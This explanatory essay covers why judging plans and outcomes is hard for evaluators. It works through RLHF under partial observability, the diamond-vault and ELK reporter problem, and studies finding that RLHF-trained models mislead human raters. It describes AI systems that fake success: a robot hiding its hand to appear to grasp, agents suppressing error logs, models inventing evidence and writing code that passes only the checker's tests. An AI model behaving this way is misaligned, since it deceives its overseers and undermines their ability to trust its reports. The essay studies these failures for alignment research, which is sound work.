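# Why it is hard to judge whether a world state or a plan is good

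## What is judged, who judges it, and where errors enter

Most goals that people would like to give an AI system, such as "keep the building secure" or "write a good summary", are hard to write down as a formula. Developers therefore often ask people to judge how good a result or a proposal is, and use those judgements to train the system or to choose what it does next. This works only to the extent that the things people judge good really are good. Even a careful and honest judge can be wrong, because the judge sees only a small part of the world, has to guess at future consequences, and may have no settled view of what counts as good.

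### The basic terms

The *evaluator*, or labeller, does the judging. It may be one person, a group, or a model that stands in for people. The evaluator cares about the *world state*, which is how things actually are, including everything that nobody looks at. But the evaluator receives an *observation*, such as a video, a log, a written report, or a test result. People don't separate the two in everyday speech. For example, they say they saw that the money was in the account when they only saw a number on a screen.

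A *plan* is a sequence of actions proposed in advance, such as a list of turns to the station. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and "take the main road unless there is a queue" is a small part of one. A trained chatbot is also a policy, since it has a way of responding to whatever a user types.

The best-known method for shaping a policy with an evaluator's judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of a system's outputs, train a second model to imitate the ratings, and then adjust the system so that its outputs score highly with the second model (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The ratings are often comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the evaluator looks at two stretches of behaviour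 and picks the one that seems better. The evaluator sometimes picks the worse one, but does so less often when the difference in worth is larger. If the evaluator sees everything, enough of these choices reveal how much each stretch is worth, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

Evaluators can also judge plans before anyone acts. This requires a *world model*, learned or written by hand, that predicts the results of actions, and a *planner* that searches for the plan with the best predicted result. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe such a system for guarding a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record. People judge whether the footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the planner searches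 through many candidate sequences. People don't have to understand the actions themselves, and they couldn't understand the complicated sequences.

RLHF involves rating an output that already exists and planning involves rating a forecast, but the two overlap. When an evaluator rates advice or a payroll program, the consequences are still in the future, so the evaluator is also forecasting, but without a written model.

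### True value and judged value

Write *p* for a plan and *s* for a world state that could result from it. The true value of the plan is

V(p) = Σ T(s|p) · U(s)

Here T(s|p) is the real probability that carrying out *p* leads to *s*, U(s) is the real worth of *s*, and the sum runs over every state that could result. A plan with a 90% chance of a state worth 1 and a 10% chance of a state worth 0 has a value of 0.9. Decision theorists call this sum expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes it as the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome. The state *s* can be a whole history rather than just the final state, so that harm done along the way counts against a plan that ends well. The same sum gives the value of a policy when *p* is a policy instead of a plan.

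The evaluator has none of these quantities to hand. In place of the real consequences T there is a prediction, T̂. In place of the state there is an observation of it, O(s), and in place of real worth there is a judgement Û, which the evaluator forms from that observation. So the plan's judged value is

V̂(p) = Σ T̂(s|p) · Û(O(s))

A planner returns the plan with the highest V̂. Whoever relies on the planner hopes that this plan also has the highest V, or near enough. The difference between the two values splits exactly into two sums:

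V̂(p) − V(p) = Σ [T̂(s|p) − T(s|p)] · Û(O(s)) + Σ T(s|p) · [Û(O(s)) − U(s)]

The sum on the left comes entirely from *wrong prediction*, while the sum on the right combines *lost information* with *wrong or undefined judgement*. Most disputes about evaluators are about one of these three problems, which need different fixes.

**Wrong prediction.** Decision theorists disagree about what the probabilities in an expected utility are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective chances, a person's own degrees of belief, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. When judging plans, it helps to distinguish at least the objective chance of an outcome, T, from the probability that the world model or the evaluator assigns to it, T̂. Even a small error in T̂ can matter, because a planner searches for plans with high scores, and some plans score high only because T̂ is wrong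 about them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Observations can leave out information an evaluator needs. If two world states produce the same observation, even the wisest evaluator cannot tell them apart by looking. When Wen and colleagues watched people with programming experience check computer programs, the checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or awkward inputs. The benchmark that supplied the tasks has about 34 tests per problem. A program that handles small inputs but breaks on large ones can give the same results on two or three easy tests as a program that works.

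**Wrong or undefined judgement.** Sometimes an evaluator can observe everything they need and still reach the wrong verdict. People hurry, and they give too much credit to answers that are long, confident or flattering. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three rewards. The first is the correctness that developers want, which untimed experts typically establish at great expense. The second is the rating that an ordinary person gives under time pressure, used as a proxy for correctness. The third is an automatic imitation of that rating, which is what RLHF actually optimises, and it reproduces the weaknesses of the people it imitates.

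An evaluator who ranks all outcomes correctly can still choose the wrong plan by misjudging how *much* better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. A judgment that one outcome is better than another doesn't include the size of the difference. The model that Lang and colleagues use infers it from how consistently the evaluator chooses, with choices near 50/50 indicating a small difference. This works if human errors follow the pattern the model assumes. Lang and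 colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false in practice and say they adopt it as an optimistic one.

In some cases, U may have no definite value at all. Perhaps nothing settles whether the life of an ascetic monk is better or worse than that of a happy libertine. If utility measures a single person's preferences, there is also no clear way to weigh Alice's gain against Bob's loss. An evaluator who puts a number on such a state has not misjudged U, since U has no true value there, but the planner will treat the number like any other. Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoid these cases. They want to know whether people can get even plain facts out of a capable system, such as whether a camera shows what is actually in the room.

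These errors matter only if they change the ranking. An evaluator who overrates every plan by the same amount still picks the best one, but an evaluator who overrates some plans more than others may pick a worse one.

### Two plans for one diamond

In this simplified version of the diamond problem, with invented figures, a vault holds a diamond and has one camera. A state is worth 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise. Plan A locks the door and leaves the camera showing what is in the vault. Plan B plays an old recording on the camera's screen and does little to secure the door.

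| | Diamond is safe (true value) | Camera shows a diamond (judged value) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: lock the door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plan B: replay a recording | 0.50 | 0.99 |

An evaluator who relies on the camera prefers B by 0.09, but B is actually worse by 0.40. The world model forecast the footage correctly for both plans, and the evaluator correctly saw a diamond on the screen. The whole overestimate of 0.49 comes from lost information, because a full vault and an empty vault with a looped recording give the same picture.

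Making the evaluator more suspicious of pictures in general would not help. Suppose it gives a picture of a diamond only 0.7 and an empty picture 0. Plan A now scores 0.63 and plan B scores 0.693, so B still ranks higher. A discount that applies equally to both plans doesn't change their order, as long as a picture of a diamond scores higher than a picture without one.

An evaluator who knew that plan B involves a recording would ignore the picture, put the chance of safety at 0.5 and choose A. Lang and colleagues make the general point that an evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, and reasons perfectly about how the environment works, will judge its value correctly even without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic. In a vault with thousands of motors and switches, for example, plan B would be a long list of settings, none of them labelled "replay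 the recording".

Two variations on the example illustrate the other errors. Suppose plan C relies on a guard dog and the camera shows what really happens, but the world model predicts a 95% chance of success when the real chance is 60%. C then ranks above A because of a wrong prediction. Plan D swaps the diamond for a piece of glass that any jeweller could spot on the screen. If the evaluator is not a jeweller and approves the plan, the error is in the judgement, because the screen showed enough information to reject it.

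### Potemkin's villages

A Potemkin village is a front that makes things look better than they are. In 1787 the Russian empress Catherine II travelled with foreign ambassadors through southern lands that her empire had recently taken. Grigory Potemkin, the governor, wanted the territory to impress them. According to the story, he had sham villages put up along the Dnieper, with his men dressed as peasants. After the imperial barge passed a village, the men were said to take it apart and rebuild it downstream overnight.

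Historians doubt that this happened. Georg von Helbig, the Saxon diplomat who published the story, was not on the journey and relied on rumours at court in St Petersburg. Scholars who have re-examined the letters and memoirs think that Potemkin openly decorated real towns.

The legend still illustrates the problem well. Catherine's view from the barge is the observation, and the province behind the riverbank is the world state. A front of painted boards costs far less than a prosperous village and looks just as good from the water. Someone judging from the barge would rate a governor who spends everything on boards above one who spends the same sum on drains. In the historians' version, visitors can make allowances if they know that the towns have been dressed up for them, just as an evaluator who knew about the recording could.

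*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the Potemkin image separately, to describe models that pass tests of a concept, for instance by defining it correctly, without understanding it.

### Deception with and without a deceiver

Some of the literature considers AI systems that might deceive people intentionally. In deceptive alignment, a much-discussed hypothetical, a system leads people to believe it shares their goals while it plans to take control later. Lang and colleagues study a different kind of deception, which doesn't require intent. They count a system's behaviour as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs in the evaluator and scores better as a result.

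A false appearance can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a program generates a million random settings for the vault's machinery, predicts the footage for each, and returns the one whose footage most reliably shows a diamond. By chance, a few of the settings make the recorder loop. Settings that leave the recorder working score only as well as they stop thieves, and thieves sometimes get through. Looped footage shows the diamond even after a theft, so the program returns a setting that produces a loop. It does so only because it ranks settings by their predicted footage, without modeling the evaluator or aiming to mislead.

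Wen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training. They applied a standard RLHF procedure, not designed to reward misleading people, to a small language model that answered questions about long passages. Under one of their reward models, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the answers became hardly any more accurate. They call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. The result leaves open whether the model itself had anything that should be called an intention. The models had around seven billion parameters and the evaluators had three minutes per question, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the experiment shows that the effect can arise without anyone arranging for it.

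The arguments about evaluators depend only on this weaker kind of deception, which selection for good appearances produces. They would hold even for a system with no goals of its own, so proving that a system harbours no ill will would not refute them. The distinction also matters in practice. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on a hidden cue, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that ordinary RLHF produced.

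## How a bad state of the world can look good to the evaluator

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. Researchers used people's judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot to pick things up. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The robot was an early test of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of clips to teach a computer to play Atari games and make simulated bodies walk. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, while the figure practised for about 70 hours. This worked because a backflip is easy to recognise on video. A grasp is harder to judge because it depends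 on how far the hand is from the object, and a flat picture shows distance badly.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth and tell a hovering hand from a gripping one. But somebody first had to notice that the hand only appeared to grip, and work out that the evaluators were missing depth information.

### What training learns from a partial view

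Lang and colleagues built a general theory of cases like this. They assume an evaluator who knows what is good and compares behaviour as consistently as the standard theory of RLHF requires. The evaluator's only limitation is seeing just part of what happens and having to guess the rest.

Write *s* for a whole sequence of states, such as everything that happens during one attempt at a grasp. Its true worth, G(s), is the sum of the rewards that the evaluator would give to each state if they could see it. What reaches the evaluator is a sequence of observations, *o*. From *o* they form a belief B(s|o), the probability they assign to each sequence of states that might lie behind it. The observation then seems to be worth

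(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a hovering hand is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks that four out of five pictures that appear to show a grasp are real, it will value each of them at 0.8, whether the hand is grasping or hovering.

When the evaluator compares two observations, they prefer *o* to *o′* with probability

σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

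The positive number β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better-looking option. With β = 1, the evaluator picks that option 73% of the time if it looks better by 1 point, and 95% of the time if it looks better by 3 points. Researchers call an evaluator who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*.

A standard RLHF system in effect runs this formula backwards to recover differences in worth. But it assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats the worth of the appearance as the worth of the states themselves. What it learns, up to an added constant, is

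G_obs(s) = E[(B·G)(o)]

The expectation is over the observations that *s* might produce. If *s* always produces the same observation O(s), then G_obs(s) is (B·G)(O(s)), which is 0.8 for both the real grasp and the fake one.

Training then searches for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. The evaluator wants the policy with the highest average G, called J. J_obs and J are the judged value and the true value from the earlier formulas, applied to a policy. The agent acts in the real environment, so no prediction can go wrong, and the evaluator's values are assumed to be correct. Any gap between J_obs and J therefore comes from lost information. If real grasps sometimes slip and visibly drop the object, while a hovering hand always looks like a successful grasp, the policy of hovering has the higher J_obs.

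### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single sequence of states, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors over everything that a policy π brings about. Then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy, which they choose to be a truly optimal one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overrates it more than the reference policy (higher E⁺) and also scores it higher (higher J_obs). A policy shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underrates it less than the reference policy (lower E⁻) but it does worse in reality (lower J).

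Making an evaluator better informed can be part of a failure if it takes time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If they go through last week's work in detail for the whole hour, the advisor understands it more accurately, but the student has wasted most of the meeting.

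A policy is "RLHF-optimal" if it maximises the return that standard RLHF would learn from unlimited comparisons. The paper's main theorem (Theorem 4.5) assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that is RLHF-optimal but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is truly optimal but not RLHF-optimal.

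The proof follows from the equation above. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the RLHF-optimal one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. E⁺ − E⁻ equals this difference, so it increases too, which means that E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. A rise in both E⁺ and J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in both E⁻ and J is overjustification.

The theorem needs the condition that the truly optimal policy is not also RLHF-optimal, although Lang and colleagues leave it out when they restate the theorem in their appendix. Suppose that the evaluator is certain that every picture of a grasp shows a real grasp, and that a gripping policy and a hovering policy both produce the picture every time. The two policies tie on J_obs, so RLHF might return either. The hovering policy has the higher E⁺, but its J_obs is no higher and its E⁻ is no lower, so neither definition applies to it, even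 though it is obviously worse.

The theorem also allows for an overrated policy to be the best one. Lang and colleagues construct small examples of this, and others in which a poor policy looks *worse* than it is. The second case can happen when an excellent action looks the same as a terrible one. The agent then learns to avoid the excellent action and take a mediocre one that the evaluator slightly underrates. So an evaluator who finds out that the agent has been doing better than they thought can't conclude that it is doing the best it could.

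The same problems arise in direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains a system on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues show that it also learns from how things look if the people making the comparisons see only part of the situation.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, which logs both success and failure, or install it with an added instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

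Working drivers are worth 1 and working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further *r*, because the evaluator dislikes having information hidden from them.

A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the second explanation a probability of *h*, the log seems worth 1 − h(5 + r). A log with a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding failures therefore scores better than showing them whenever

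h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the agent does better by showing its errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a clean log conceals a failure. If the evaluator dislikes concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold falls to 1/2. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because the two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails.

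The table gives the values when the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent... | True value | Judged value if h = 0.5 | Judged value if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At h = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator overrates that policy by 1.5 but doesn't overrate the honest one, so this is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9, RLHF selects the honest policy, which is the best one.

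Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is then best and is worth 1, whereas trying to install CUDA openly is worth −2.5. But an evaluator with h = 0.9 suspects that a log mentioning only the drivers is a cover-up, and values it at −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation openly, even though it will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to keep the evaluator from underrating its behavior.

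Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy. A hidden attempt that fails produces the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds produces a much better log, so a hidden attempt always looks better on average.

### Logs that are too long

In a second example, an agent has installed Python and may now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal installation records only errors, so a successful one leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can instead ask for a verbose log, which proves that the installation succeeded, but the evaluator doesn't want to read the extra output.

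The paper assigns a value of 5 to installing NumPy, and subtracts 1 for a failed installation and *r* for an unwanted long log. If *r* = 1 and half of installations succeed, installing NumPy quietly is worth 2.0 on average, installing it with a verbose log is worth 1.5, and skipping it is worth 0.

Suppose the log doesn't mention NumPy, and the evaluator assigns probability *d* to the agent having installed it silently. If *d* = 0.9, the evaluator values skipping NumPy at 4.5 and either kind of installation at less than 2, so the agent learns to skip it and let the evaluator believe it was probably installed. If *d* = 0.1, the evaluator values skipping at only 0.5, so the agent learns to produce long logs, which still score 1.5. The agent's choice changes at *d* = 0.3.

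The quiet installation is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it at any level of trust, because to the evaluator a successful quiet installation looks the same as skipping NumPy, and a failed one looks worse.

The example also shows that the formal definition of overjustification is broader than the idea behind it. When d = 0.9, Lang and colleagues mark the agent's decision to skip NumPy as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The definition applies because the evaluator slightly underrates the quiet installation but doesn't underrate skipping it, and skipping is worse. But the agent hasn't given up anything to make good work look good, because it hasn't done the work.

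### Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

Standard RLHF goes wrong in these examples because it assumes the evaluator sees everything. One remedy is to tell the learning system what the evaluator can see and what they would believe after seeing it. The system can then look for a G that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs.

Lang and colleagues show that the choices determine the true G up to an added constant, which is harmless, and a further set of changes that they call the *ambiguity*. A change to G belongs to the ambiguity if it can be produced by changing the rewards of individual states and if, for every observation, it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. Such a change doesn't affect any choice the evaluator would make, so no amount of data can rule it out.

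In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Both cases are really worth 11, counting the drivers. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, we can infer only their average value, 11, from the evaluator's choices. Values of 111 for a success with errors hidden and −89 for a success with errors shown would fit those choices just as well. A system that learned those values would hide errors whenever it could, even if it had a perfect model of what the evaluator sees.

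The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity. A quiet installation and a skipped one still look the same, but the evaluator's choices among the other logs determine the value of each state, which is enough to distinguish the two.

To test the method, Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator and gave a learning system the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences in each example. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four cases they ran, while the version that modelled the evaluator's view learned the best policy in three. It failed in the CUDA case with h = 0.5, where the theory predicts a remaining ambiguity. The theory also predicts an ambiguity in the other CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute their success there to luck.

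The experiments also varied the evaluator's beliefs and dislikes to find the thresholds at which standard RLHF changes its behaviour. These matched the predictions exactly for CUDA, and in all but four cases for NumPy. The simulated worlds are tiny (the CUDA example has seven states), so the experiments mostly confirm the algebra and don't show that the correction would work with real people.

This method would be hard to apply to real people, because somebody has to know what the evaluator believes. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a belief about every file and process on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. An approximate model may be good enough in some cases. They prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred G. With ambiguity, modelling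 the beliefs can make the outcome worse. In one of their examples, some of the values that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

Evaluators could avoid modelling beliefs by inspecting a few cases completely, which takes a lot of resources, and many others partially. They could also ask the AI system about the parts they can't see, but they would then need to know whether its answers can be trusted.

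### How much depends on the assumptions

Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but RLHF can go wrong even without assuming that they are, as one of Lang and colleagues' examples shows. An agent chooses between three actions. The first leads to a poor result and the second to a decent one. The third nearly always leads to an excellent result that looks exactly like the decent one, but occasionally leads to the poor one. The third action is best, but RLHF won't learn to prefer it, however the evaluator compares results. If the evaluator prefers what the decent and excellent results look like, RLHF favours the second action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer what the poor result looks like, RLHF favours the first.

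Inferring the size of a preference from how consistently people choose also has a problem, because someone who chooses each of two options half the time might have no opinion about them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up their answers on the spot, especially about values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being random. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, a system that modelled an evaluator's view perfectly could still learn preferences that the evaluator doesn't have.

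The theorem applies even if nobody knows the evaluator's beliefs, which only the correction requires. But it assumes those beliefs are fixed, and real evaluators can learn what the agent is doing. If the CUDA evaluator discovered that the agent always hides its errors, they would read every clean log as a hidden failure. With r = 1, a clean log would then seem worth −5, compared with −4 for an open failure, and the agent would do better to show its errors. The incentive to hide errors therefore lasts only as long as the evaluators giving feedback don't realise the agent is hiding them. This limits the result, but it helps little if they find out after the system is in use.

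The proof that RLHF maximises J_obs also assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If a camera sometimes glitches at random, for example, the system can no longer recover G_obs by inverting the choice formula, and the proof fails. The rest of the argument still holds, so any system that maximises J_obs, for whatever reason, faces the same two failures.

Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, so their theory doesn't cover an AI system that manages someone's savings and simply tells them that the savings are growing. Such a system can create a false impression in more ways than the theory describes.

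Finally, the theorem concerns policies that are perfectly optimised for J_obs. It doesn't establish how large the overestimate will be, or whether real training gets close enough to such a policy for the problem to matter.

### Real people judging answers and programs

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect with real people. Their evaluators had everything they needed on the screen, but little time. In the question-answering task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. In the programming task, ten experienced students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. They were paid more for getting it right. None of them knew whether an output came from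 the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used three training rewards, two for questions and one for programs. For questions, one reward model was trained to imitate the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and the other those of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward was meant to mimic the students' own simple tests, and it agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

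In all three settings RLHF increased the share of outputs that people approved, but it barely increased the share that were correct.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
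| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, people ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating the model's programs after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply getting careless. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

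After RLHF, the model's arguments were more convincing. Before, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and people noticed. Afterward, it stuck to one answer and backed it with better-sounding evidence, some of it made up. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, a program from after RLHF passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

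Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Whether the finding holds up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that much of the result may be due to "major bugs". They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it especially easy for the model to exploit the reward. Their full post discusses problems in all three settings. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

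The original paper by Wen and colleagues may have a weakness. It lists what went into each stage of training, and for the question-answering task the list includes the question and the possible answers but not the passage. If the list is accurate, the model had no good way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to check it, so persuasive writing would have been almost the only way to score higher. However, the list may be incomplete, because the paper also describes the model picking out fragments of the passages to support its answers.

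A reader commenting on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but the reader was not persuaded. According to another comment, an AI model searched the original code and found truncated inputs, but the commenter had not checked this, so it is weak evidence.

The critics accept the general idea but object to this experiment as evidence for it. In another copy of the post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they say it is clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in practice.

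Bugs in the training wouldn't change the finding that people who didn't know which model had produced each output accepted more of the wrong ones after training. If the training was faulty, the figures still show that a flawed reward can produce a model that fools people, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. A rerun of one setting doesn't prove that the other two would fail as well, but for now the 18- to 24-point increases shouldn't be treated as typical of RLHF.

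*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the highest possible rating, a 48% increase over the original model. In a test set called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with technically true statements. The paper reports increases on other test sets too. Ratings and misleading language rose together, but this doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' result because the paper measures misleading language rather than people's mistaken verdicts.

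*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a related problem, in which models become too ready to agree with their users. It gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the learned reward, which then changes the model's behaviour. The evaluator may see the whole answer and still wrongly reward it because it agrees with what they already believed. Lang and colleagues' correction would not help with this, because it assumes that an evaluator who could see everything would judge correctly.

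## What a labeller who never errs would and would not fix

Developers could try to fix these failures by paying experts to label, giving them plenty of time and checking their work until the labels contained no mistakes. How much this would help depends on what counts as a mistake, because a "perfect" labeller can mean at least three different things.

An *error-free labeller* gives the right answer in every case they label, but can skip any case they are unsure about. They make no mistakes from haste or gullibility. But developers want systems that behave well in cases nobody has labelled, and correct labels for easy cases don't determine what a system will do in hard ones.

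An *ideal reasoner* draws the best possible conclusion from what they observe. Long or flattering answers don't sway them, but they still can't distinguish two world states that produce the same picture. Suppose a policy keeps the diamond safe on half of nights, and the camera shows a diamond every night. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would put the chance that the diamond is safe at 50% every night. That is the right value for the policy, as Lang and colleagues' result implies, but the owner can't learn from it whether the diamond is there tonight.

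An *all-seeing labeller* observes the whole world state, so a hovering hand or a looped recording can't fool them. They can still value the wrong things. They can also fail to understand what they see. A list of every atom's position in the vault contains enough information to tell whether the diamond is there, but hardly anyone could work out the answer from it. If they are judging a plan, the resulting state doesn't exist yet, so they depend on a forecast like everyone else.

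Careful labelling mostly produces error-free labels, because developers can choose easy cases but can't give people perfect inference or complete sight.

### The SmartVault and its reporter

Christiano and colleagues use the diamond problem to work out what error-free labels can achieve. Their SmartVault is a building full of sensors and motors. As before, the system searches for actions that its predictor forecasts will lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions make the footage misleading.

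Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally, but one of their rough criteria is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its forecasts.

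Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's computation of what is happening to answer questions in plain language. An evaluator could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the thief took it. They call the task of getting honest answers from the reporter *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

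The simplest way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, where the AI system operating the vault is weak enough that people can follow everything that happens. The system sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The developers hope it will also answer honestly when a stronger system runs the vault.

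### Two reporters with the same score

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to work out how probable different values of the others are.

The two nets may have different variables. A person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

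An honest reporter, called the *direct translator*, would find the diamond in the predictor's variables and pick the matching value in the human's net. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

The table shows how each reporter would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" in four simple cases.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
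|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No |
| The thief steals it behind a crooked photograph that anyone would notice | No | No | No |
| The thief steals it behind a fake that nobody could notice | None: too hard to label | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. In every case that people label correctly, the truth matches what a person would believe, so both reporters have zero loss. More labels of the same kind wouldn't separate them, so something other than the labels has to determine which one training finds.

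If training produces the human simulator, the reporter adds no protection. It will approve any plan whose footage and actions would convince a person, and the search procedure will keep finding such plans.

### Why a few wrong labels matter

Real labels contain mistakes, some of them predictable. If a trick fools nearly everyone who watches a certain kind of video, the human simulator will reproduce their mistake and the direct translator won't. Random slips don't separate the two reporters this way, because neither can predict them.

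Suppose 10 labels out of 10,000 contain predictable mistakes and the rest are right. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, and the direct translator matches 9,990. Training only to minimize the loss will therefore favor the human simulator, which repeats people's errors.

Training can also penalise some other feature of a reporter, such as its size. Write *P* for the penalty and ε for the share of labels with predictable mistakes, and count each mismatched label as one unit of loss. The direct translator then has an average loss of ε, and the human simulator has none. Training prefers the direct translator only if

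P(human simulator) − P(direct translator) > ε

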